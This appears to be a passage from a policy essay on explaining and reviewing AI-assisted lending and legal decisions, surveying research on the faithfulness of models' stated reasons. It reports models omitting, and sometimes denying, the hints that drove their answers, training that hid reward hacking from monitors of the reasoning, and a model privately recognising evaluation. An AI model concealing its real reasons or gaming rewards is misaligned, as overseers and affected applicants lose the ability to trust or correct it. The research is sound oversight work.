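1. The duties assume a model that returns an estimate and a person who turns the estimate into a decision.
2. A generative system returns reasons or actions, with no separate estimate for anyone to explain or review.
3. The duties therefore do not fit generative systems, and lawmakers should not apply them.

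The first premise is true of only some texts. US bank supervisors defined a model by its quantitative estimates. But GMAC used no model when it refused Terry Fischl a car loan, and the Fifth Circuit still found its reasons inadequate. The usual reply to the lawyer is that the law regulates the decision, whatever produced it. That seems right to us for the duty to give reasons, but it works less well for model risk management, where the definition of a model determines what the guidance covers.

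The reply leaves open whether a bank can comply. Difficulty in complying isn't enough reason to drop a duty, because a lender that cannot find out why its system refused people can use a different system. The CFPB took roughly this position in a 2022 circular that it has since withdrawn. Lawmakers might still relax the duty if customers would lose a great deal without the system, but the argument for doing so would rest on that loss, not on categories.

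The argument against carrying the two duties over is stronger for AI agents. Suppose a customer writes to her bank about a missed payment. An agent reads the message, retrieves her account, applies the hardship policy, lowers her card limit and drafts a letter. An employee reviews and approves the letter, but the limit has already changed. Or suppose an agent keeps asking an applicant for more documents until she gives up. The bank may then have no recorded refusal to explain. The duties still apply to the decisions in both cases, but someone has to work out beforehand which of the agent's actions are decisions, which was not necessary with a credit scorecard.

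### Whether people meet the standard themselves

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics of opaque AI demand a kind of transparency that people cannot provide. Their opponent Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
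2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

In support of the first step, Zerilli and colleagues point out that a sentencing judge can list the factors she weighed but cannot report the mental process that gave each factor its weight. A loan officer may favour an applicant for being well dressed and then cite income as the reason. We accept such reasons because they are the kind people give each other to justify their actions. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her choice without any account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to explanation, but they think an account of which factors counted, or of what would have changed the result, should satisfy it.

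Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic source of evidence about human self-knowledge. It reviews experiments in which people failed to notice what had influenced them. In one, students wrote essays against their own views, changed their opinions, and then reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour largely by applying theories about what would plausibly cause it. They accepted that such explanations will be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. On this view, a loan officer who cites late payments as the reason for a decision may well be right, but probably won't mention the applicant's good suit if that was the real influence.

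More recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier studies implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. These correlated with the reported weights at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers were probably not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. Participants were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used, with between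 35% and 47% reporting these correctly, compared with about 17% by chance.

These participants chose from structured lists of attributes and knew in advance to pay attention to how they chose. A judge with a long file and a nervous witness is in a worse position to notice how they reach a decision. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong for simple, structured choices, though it may hold for messier ones. How often a language model's stated reasons match its real ones is a separate experimental question.

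Even if the first step is true, it gives a bank only limited support. Zerilli and colleagues were writing about deep learning systems in general, and the explanations they recommended came from querying the model to see which inputs mattered. A paragraph that a language model writes to defend its own recommendation has not been tested in this way. The law also does not always accept a person's plausible justification. The Supreme Court, for example, rejected the US government's contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

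Hill disputes the second step. He thinks we can tolerate hidden processes in people because those processes are stable, similar from one person to the next and reasonably safe, whereas AI systems differ from each other, change quickly and may discriminate in new ways. This worry applies to a rented language model that the vendor can replace at any time. But Hill doesn't measure the difference in stability he asserts, and a bank that freezes one model version might get steadier decisions from it than from 200 loan officers.

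A more practical reply is that an organisation can question people, sanction them and compare them with their colleagues. We think the first two points favour people. A tribunal can ask an official what she read and check her answer against her notes, while a language model asked the same question generates new text. On sanctions, Zerilli and colleagues answer that penalties exist because people face temptations that machines do not. That is true of the machine, but the bank that chose it may profit from fast refusals, and somebody has to put things right for a customer it has wronged. Comparison is easier with software, because a bank can run the same file twice with one fact changed, whereas an officer would remember the first version.

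A single model also repeats its mistakes across many cases. A loan officer who misreads 2% of the 500 files she handles each year wrongs 10 people, while the same fault in a bank's only model affects 2,000 people if it handles 100,000 files. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale justifies a special standard for machines, since a supreme court's rulings also bind millions. They would let the standard depend on the stakes, but by that principle the bank's model needs closer scrutiny than any one of its officers. A fault repeated 2,000 times is also much easier to find in a sample than one that affects 10 customers, so scale is a better argument for testing the model than for giving refused applicants a longer explanation.

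Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from machines because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This may explain why the double standard is popular, but it doesn't affect whether Hill's reasons for it are good.

### Using models that people can follow

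The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by choosing a different model. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), to shorten a long title, she argues roughly as follows:

1. An after-the-fact explanation is a simplified copy of a model. If the copy matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model, so the copy must be wrong somewhere.
2. In serious decisions, an explanation that may be wrong is dangerous, because the people relying on it cannot tell where it fails.
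3. A model that people can follow directly is often about as accurate.
4. So organisations should use such models for serious decisions.

Cynthia Rudin's best-known example is a list of three or four rules about age, sex and past offences. It predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

The first step works only against a claim to have explained the whole model. A statement about one applicant, such as "you would have been approved with €600 more a month", can be exactly true even though it could not replace the model. If the model always gives the same output for the same file, the bank can confirm the statement with a single run. The third step is a factual claim, and whether it holds varies by task. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations, which they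 call "fool's gold", but they expect interpretable models to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine. They want policymakers to face that trade-off openly. Zerilli and colleagues are more opposed to giving up accuracy, since they see no reason to do so for a level of transparency that human experts don't reach either.

Free text makes Rudin's advice harder to follow. Her strongest evidence comes from data already in named columns. Suppose an applicant writes that she missed two payments while her mother was in hospital and has paid on time since March. Before a scorecard can use this, someone must create a column such as "temporary hardship", and a person or a model must decide whether her letter qualifies. If a language model decides, the labelling is opaque instead of the refusal. That is still an improvement, because a reviewer can compare a yes-or-no label with one sentence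 in a letter. But the applicant is worse off if her circumstances match no column.

Some tasks have no interpretable alternative to a language model, since a scorecard cannot summarise evidence or draft a judgment. Rudin's principle seems strongest in ordinary lending, where scorecards already work. A bank that replaces a scorecard with a language model should be able to show what it gained. Designs that combine scorecards and language models might keep some of the benefits of each.

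### Describing a rule and justifying it

A credit scorecard might deduct 30 points from anyone who fills in the application after midnight. The lender can describe this rule perfectly and the applicant can understand it, yet neither may know why it should count or whether it is fair. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call such a rule nonintuitive. They call a model inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules even when they can inspect them. They argue that credit law, the GDPR and technical explanation methods deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

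Selbst and Barocas argue that the law mostly requires explanations so that somebody can judge a decision against standards such as non-discrimination and due process. A description of the model's decision rule allows that judgement only if the reader can see intuitively why the rule makes sense. Machine learning is often valuable because it finds patterns that intuition misses. In those cases, they conclude, a description will not show whether the rule is defensible, so developers should also document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

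This seems right but incomplete, because a strange rule can be judged by evidence as well as intuition. The lender could check whether midnight applicants really default more often and whether the deduction falls more heavily on a protected group. The applicant can't check either from her letter, since Regulation B entitles her only to the bare description.

Language models create the opposite difficulty, because their explanations are easy to understand but may not be accurate. A model trained on human writing will readily explain a loan refusal by saying that irregular income makes repayment less certain. That would be a decent justification, but it may not describe what led to the refusal. This matters because most research on explainable AI, according to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified. People can accept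 a good justification without learning the actual basis of the decision.

Documentation would also help less here. The bank can record its prompt, its tests and its reasons for choosing the vendor. But no developer decided how many points to deduct for irregular income, so there is no such decision to record.

How much this matters depends on the legal setting. A lender's letter fails if it cites factors that did not drive the decision, however good the justification sounds. A reader can check the statute cited in a judge's reasons regardless of who drafted them. If a tribunal member verifies each step and reaches the conclusion herself, it matters less that a model suggested it. It matters more where the law leaves room for discretion, as with the length of a sentence or the credibility of a witness. A model might write an equally sound opinion for either side, so the quality of the reasons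 is no evidence that the choice between the sides was unbiased.

### Reviewers as cover for bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, they assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green thinks the evidence contradicts. Second, they legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when asked whether it should use the system at all.

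The argument about the second flaw is that requiring human review lets in systems that policy should have kept out. When a system is too unreliable or too contentious to use alone, policy permits it on condition that a person reviews the output, but the reviewer leaves most of the faults in place.

Whether the policy helps claimants depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 60 of every 1,000 eligible claimants and reviewers catch 20 of those errors, leaving 40. If the agency would have used the system anyway, review helps 20 people. If it would otherwise have kept its old staff, who wrongly refused 25, the policy leads to 15 more wrongful refusals. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and working conditions affect the number. According to Hindi (2025), Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often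 have tight schedules and many cases.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a bank that adds a genuine reviewer is no longer subject to the restriction on fully automated decisions, so review can make an automated system permissible. Green argues that using review to legitimise a system would be a problem even if reviewers performed well, because attention shifts from the choice of system to the individual case. We find this plausible but less certain, because a competent reviewer with the power to stop a system could also draw attention to its faults.

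Green's assumption that algorithms follow predetermined rules while people supply the discretion needs adjusting for generative systems. A language model can take the hospital stay into account without anyone having written a rule about it, so the need to handle unusual cases becomes a weaker reason for having a human reviewer.

### Reviewers who take the blame

Human oversight may also harm the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. She argues that operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, while the technology keeps its reputation.

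During the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had left a recurring fault in the pipes unfixed. Journalists at first blamed human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking, but the public soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down.

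A loan officer seems to be in a similar position. The bank chooses the model, sets her quota and shows her half a page per file, but her name goes on the refusal. However, Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she gives a counterexample. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. This was partly because they could not have known about the fault and partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the fault.

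Biased lending also tends to come to light slowly, through audits and statistics, so the bank may well get the blame. A single shocking case, such as a family wrongly cut off from benefits, looks more like Uber's crash. Some reviewers also have plenty of control. A lawyer who files a brief with invented cases could have looked them up, so the term "crumple zone" doesn't seem to fit her.

Elish's argument is strongest against duties that make a reviewer responsible without giving them time, information or authority. It does not necessarily count against naming a responsible person. For example, the British regime that holds named executives responsible for parts of a firm could assign responsibility to someone who helped choose the system and can withdraw it.

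### Reasons for keeping a person

Accountability is one of the two main reasons for keeping a person in these decisions, and the executive who bought the system can often provide it better than the clerk who approves its output. But the executive's accountability does not help a customer who wants someone to reconsider her case. For her, accountability means a person who must answer questions about the decision and can change it.

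The other reason is dignity, since someone facing a serious decision is arguably owed the attention of a person who can understand her situation and be moved by what she says. Reuben Binns, of Oxford's computer science department, makes a related argument about individual justice, that a system that generalises from other people's cases may fail to judge hers on its merits. A language model complicates this because it can respond to the details of her letter more fully than a tired official would, so its defenders could say that she has been heard. We doubt that a fluent reply is enough, but anyone who thinks dignity means having one's particular facts considered, whether by a person or a machine, will disagree.

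The dignity argument does not depend on reviewers being accurate, so evidence that they make mistakes does not refute it. But hearings harm other applicants if reviewers overturn some correct approvals or delay everyone's application by three weeks. That harm seems justified when the state is about to end someone's welfare payments, and much less clearly so when the decision concerns a phone contract at ten euros a month.

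Dignity also supports a narrower duty than its advocates sometimes suggest, namely a hearing with somebody who reads the person's account and has the power to decide. It does not support having an employee approve 300 drafts a day, and a customer who is told that "a member of our team reviewed your case" after such a check may be worse served than one who knows that nobody did. If dignity were the only concern, a real hearing on request would be better than a signature on every file. Selbst and Barocas also consider dignity as a reason for explanation and conclude that it cannot by itself address the concerns about automated decisions. An applicant could, for example, receive a respectful explanation of a discriminatory rule.

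### Questions of fact

| Argument | What reasoning can settle | What depends on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Category mistake | A new kind of output does not cancel a duty attached to the decision | Whether organisations can identify all the decisions an agent takes |
| Double standard | Human opacity does not make every plausible text an acceptable reason | How accurately people and models report what influenced them |
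| Interpretable models | Of two equally accurate models, the one people can follow is preferable | How much accuracy a particular task would lose |
| Explanation and justification | A true description may leave fairness open, and a good justification may leave the cause open | Whether the stated factors predict the outcome, and whom they disadvantage |
| Legitimation | A review requirement can do net harm if it licenses a bad system | How many errors reviewers catch, and what the organisation would otherwise do |
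| Blame | A reviewer's responsibility should not exceed her control | How much time, information and authority reviewers have |
| Dignity | A nominal approval is not a hearing | What real hearings cost other applicants in delay and error |

The value of human review also depends on whether a model's stated reasons are accurate. If they often differ from the real ones, even a diligent reviewer will spend her time checking the wrong points, and another ten minutes per file may not help much. If the stated reasons are usually right but reviewers approve nearly everything, a bank should look first at their workload and at what happens to employees who disagree with the model.

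## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A bank cannot tell from reading a language model's refusal letters whether they give the real reasons, because a false explanation can be as fluent as a true one. Researchers instead change something in the input and check whether the explanation accounts for any change in the answer.

### How the test works

Suppose a bank adds one sentence to a loan file: "The branch manager expects this one to be declined." It runs the model 100 times on the original file and gets 30 refusals, then 100 times on the altered file and gets 60. The bank then searches the 60 refusal letters for any mention of the branch manager.

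About 30 of those refusals would probably have happened without the added sentence, so there was no reason for their letters to mention the manager. The sentence caused roughly the other 30. If only 15 letters mention the manager, the letters for at least half of those 30 left out the cause.

Most researchers apply the test to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses the term "input-intervention monitorability" for how reliably a reader of that reasoning can detect that a particular change to the input influenced the response. The test only covers influences that somebody thought to vary, so a bank that tests for the branch manager's influence would not find out whether the applicant's spelling also affected the response.

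Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the modern version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. This bias and a second one, in which the user suggested an answer, cut accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models justified their wrong answers with arguments about the question itself, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

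Turpin and colleagues also wrote ambiguous stories about two people of different races or other social groups, with weak evidence against one of them, and then switched the evidence to the other person. The models sometimes blamed the same person both times, citing the evidence when it fitted a stereotype and discounting it when it didn't. This result is more worrying for a lender than the one with (A), because a model could cite an overdraft against one applicant and discount the same overdraft for another, and each explanation would look reasonable by itself.

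In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering disclose what influenced their answers. They inserted six kinds of hint into exam questions, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a note saying the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. They counted cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

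*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, rather than just leaving it out of their explanations, even though they had demonstrably used it.

### Results from newer models

Readers are much more likely to find out what influenced a model's answer from its thinking text than from the answer itself. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models mentioned the hint only in their thinking text in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. Someone who read the thinking text would therefore find the hint about 88% of the time, compared with 33% for someone who read only the answer.

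A refused customer's letter contains only the model's answer, not its thinking. Her bank may not see much more, since some vendors show their clients only a summary of the thinking. The 88% looks far better than the rates in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the models and hints were different, so it is weak evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

Planted hints probably make models look worse than they are on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints. It asked them whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two things swapped, and measured how often they systematically argued for contradictory answers. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on.

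The same study tried using models to check their own reasoning on hard problems. In a fresh session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off flagged all 13 questions on which humans had confirmed a blatantly illogical step, but it also raised 40 false alarms in a set of 69 questions. A bank that used a second model to screen its letters might need people to review the false alarms.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also acted on the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. Terms associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in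 the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

Lenders could easily make the same mistake. A compliance team that finds "she is 67" in a model's reasoning might penalise any mention of age until the phrase disappears. The Google result suggests that age could still affect the decisions, and the team would have lost the easiest way to notice. Vendors may also do this by accident, without their clients knowing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such incidents at Anthropic and warns that later models trained on the affected reasoning could partly inherit the effects.

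OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that make a model's reasoning less useful to a reader, which are solving problems without writing anything down and controlling what the reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies. Pre-deployment tests described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also indicate that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what frontier models are doing.

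Other results are more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer reasoning is typically more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to include as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning. This substantially restored monitorability in models where earlier training had damaged it, and also improved it in undamaged models. A large bank might reasonably ask its vendor whether it trains its models in a similar way.

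Written reasoning may not be genuine even when a task is too hard to do without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found failures at three levels of necessity. Loan decisions probably don't require written reasoning anyway. A current model can produce a plausible verdict on a short credit file without writing any intermediate steps, so the steps it does write may not have contributed to the verdict.

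### From exam questions to loan files

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, and a hint can affect the answer by shaping the written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. For example, the branch manager's sentence might lead the model to look harder at the applicant's overdrafts, which might then lead it to refuse the application. A letter citing the overdrafts would be accurate but incomplete.

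This objection is fair to raise against headlines about models that lie, but it is less help to a lender. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and an influence that doubles the refusal rate seems a good candidate for one. The test is also more lenient than it looks, because a letter passes if it mentions the manager, even if everything else in it is invented.

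An explanation that misstates what influenced a model may still give a lawful ground for the decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan, and its letter correctly says that her income is below the minimum in its lending policy. The bank could have refused her on that ground alone, whatever else influenced the model. The letter might still be defective as a statement of what the system considered, but a failed faithfulness test would not show that she should have had the loan.

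The laboratory prompts also differ from anything a bank would deploy. Most have one correct answer and a planted clue that points to it or away from it. A bank's system has a lending policy, retrieved documents and perhaps a fixed list of permitted reasons, and its file may contain forty pages of weak clues and no strong one. These differences could make the stated reasons better or worse. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found that success at detecting reliance on a hint depended more on the task, and on access to the model's internals, than on whether the model reasoned in words at all. A rate of 25% or 88% measured on exam questions therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for mortgages, and the bank has to run the test on its own files.

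### Tests on loans, jobs and appeals

Researchers have applied the first half of the test, changing one fact to see whether the answer changes, to decisions that the law regulates. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's stated race and credit score on 1,000 real mortgage applications. Models from three leading firms recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants, and the gap was widest for applicants with low scores. In the main experiment, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to be as likely to get approval as a white applicant. Instructing the model to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

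Those models are now several generations old, and a sensible lender would not put the applicant's race in the prompt. The direction of the bias wasn't consistent even then. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, including loans and insurance claims, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). Without corrective instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and disfavour people over 60. So a lender cannot assume it knows which group a new model will disadvantage.

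Anti-bias instructions, the remedy in the mortgage experiment, may not be reliable either. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested them in hiring. They worked on simple prompts but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models then favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Models could infer race from clues such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

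In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the full faithfulness test on loan approvals, hiring and university admissions. They used language models to suggest features that might matter, created pairs of files that differed in one feature, and flagged any feature that significantly shifted the decisions but was not cited as a justification in the reasoning. Across six models, the flagged features included race and gender, as well as some that auditors seldom look for, such as how formally the applicant wrote. This is probably the most useful design so far for a bank, because it partly solves the problem of not knowing which influences to test.

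Similar experiments suggest that judges' stated reasons may not be the real ones either. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had US federal judges decide a simulated war crimes appeal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether the file portrayed him sympathetically. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the legally irrelevant portrayal changed the share of judges who upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. By the standard of the hint test, the judges failed badly, although only about thirty took part.

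In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. The model followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. If a court's written reasons are supposed to rest on precedent, the model's decisions fit that standard better than the judges' did. This does not show that its decisions were more just, and a single appeal is limited evidence.

The EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the outcome, might satisfy the right to an explanation. A bank might ask the model to write one, but the model may get it wrong. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit an input so that the models' own predictions would change. The edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient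 edit, the models typically changed too little to alter the prediction. A refused applicant might therefore be told that another €200 a month would have been enough when she needed €600. The bank can catch this error by running the edited file through the model, and should never send such an explanation without doing so.

### Shares of influence for words

A bank might apply SHAP or LIME to the text to avoid relying on the model's own account of its reasons. These methods are much less useful when the inputs are tokens than on a credit model with twenty named columns, where they produce something close to a list of reasons.

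Suppose the file includes the sentence "She has not missed a payment since March." To measure what "not" contributed, the method deletes it and reruns the model on "She has missed a payment since March." The share given to "not" therefore reflects the effect of introducing a false statement. Deleting "March" may have little effect, and deleting "since" may have a large one simply because the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Salary can also look unimportant when the decision depended on it. If it appears on the applicant's form, on a payslip and in her bank statements, removing any one mention changes almost nothing.

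The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. An exact Shapley calculation considers every subset of the inputs, so 10 inputs need 1,024 versions of the file and 30 need more than a billion. An exact calculation is infeasible for a loan file of 12,000 tokens. Software can sample the subsets instead, but then the share credited to each input depends on the sample as well as the model.

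Attribution methods also have a problem with models that reason before they answer. Such a model has usually written several sentences in favour of declining before it writes "decline", and an attribution method will tend to credit those sentences. If the model's own phrase "income is too irregular" gets the most credit, the result only repeats the explanation that the bank was trying to test.

A customer can't use a list of word scores that gives "irregular" 0.11 and "since" 0.06. A validator can do little more with it, because there is no agreed way to combine word scores into a score for a factor such as length of employment. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), at the US bank Wells Fargo, note in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that the lack of structured input and output makes it hard to explain what these models produce. A validator learns more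 by removing or replacing a whole fact wherever it appears, keeping the text grammatical, and counting how often the decision changes. This is in effect the faithfulness test again, and it requires many runs per fact.

### One application, twenty runs

All of these tests assume that a file has an answer that a change can alter. Suppose a bank runs one unaltered application 20 times and gets 15 refusals and 5 approvals. If the model's true refusal rate is 75%, the chance that two new runs disagree is

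0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, or 37.5%.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. With 15 refusals out of 20, the true refusal rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%, so two runs could disagree anywhere from about 20% to 50% of the time.

It is now unclear what "the reason for refusal" means. Her letter may cite a late payment, but the late payment was also in the file on the five occasions when the model approved her. Nothing about her separates the refusals from the approvals. The bank could instead ask what makes refusal more likely, by changing one fact at a time:

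| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 15 |
| Card use reduced | 12 |
| Late payment removed | 6 |
| Both changed | 2 |

On these invented figures, the late payment is the main factor and card use may be another. Treating a principal reason as a factor that changes the refusal rate seems the most defensible reading for a system whose answers vary between runs, and a lender could report it honestly. But the fall from 15 refusals to 12 could easily be chance. The bank would need about 150 runs of each version to distinguish reliably between refusal rates of 75% and 60%. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found the same problem in OpenAI's tests and released a method for filtering out cases in which noise obscures the effect of the change.

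Even a well-measured factor, such as the late payment, only partly explains the refusal. The refusal also depended on a random draw, which standard refusal letters don't include as a possible reason.

People's judgments also vary. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) describes an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%. The bank can at least measure the model's variation easily, and can reduce it.

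The bank can reduce this variation by setting the software to always pick the most probable next token. The applicant then gets the same answer each time, barring the technical problems below, and the bank can reproduce it for an examiner. But that answer may not be the one the model gave most often when its sampling was random. Suppose 40% of runs open by discussing her steady income, and 45% of those end in refusal. The other 60% open with her late payment or her card use, 30% each, and 95% of those end in refusal. The overall refusal rate is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 75%. If each choice were a single token, software that always picked the most probable one would open with her income and then approve her.

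Fixing the sampling also hides how close the decision was. A refusal that the model would give 51% of the time looks the same as one it would give 99% of the time. The applicant gets the same result on every run, but that result is still arbitrary, and a trivial change, such as putting the payslips before the bank statements, may reverse it. The stated reasons are no more faithful than before.

Turning off randomness does not always make a model's output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different responses. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different totals,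 which occasionally changes which token scores highest. After the company rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A bank using a model that another company runs would depend on that company to make this change.

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested models on financial tasks with randomness turned off. They measured complete consistency in some small models but only 12.5% in a much larger one, though the second figure is imprecise because they used only 16 runs per condition. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real lawsuits. Even with randomness turned down as far as possible, the models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also treat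 imperfect reproducibility as something a bank's validators have to test for.

### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to examine the model's computation directly. A model processes text as activations, which are long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. For years the most ambitious aim was a complete account of the mechanism, from which a bank could learn exactly what led to a refusal.

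The leading teams no longer plan around that aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar move at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Cammarata dissents in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models, but he presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay.

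Tools that translate activations into ordinary language look more promising in the short term. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool detected cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

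The same tool can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. A lender that had removed sex from its files might use the tool to check whether the model had inferred it anyway. A positive result would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't prove that sex affected the decision, since a model can represent a fact without acting on it. To show influence, the lender would have to suppress that part of the activations and see whether the decisions changed. Karvonen and Marks did roughly this in their hiring experiments, which brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5% in every setting they tried.

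These translations are also generated text, and they can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their case studies by other methods. Lindsey thinks it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations. A description may be reliable enough to prompt an investigation but too uncertain to include in a refusal letter.

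Most banks couldn't use these tools on their main models, because a bank that rents a model through a vendor's interface receives only text, not activations. To examine activations, it would have to run a downloadable model on its own machines or persuade the vendor to examine them.

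## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

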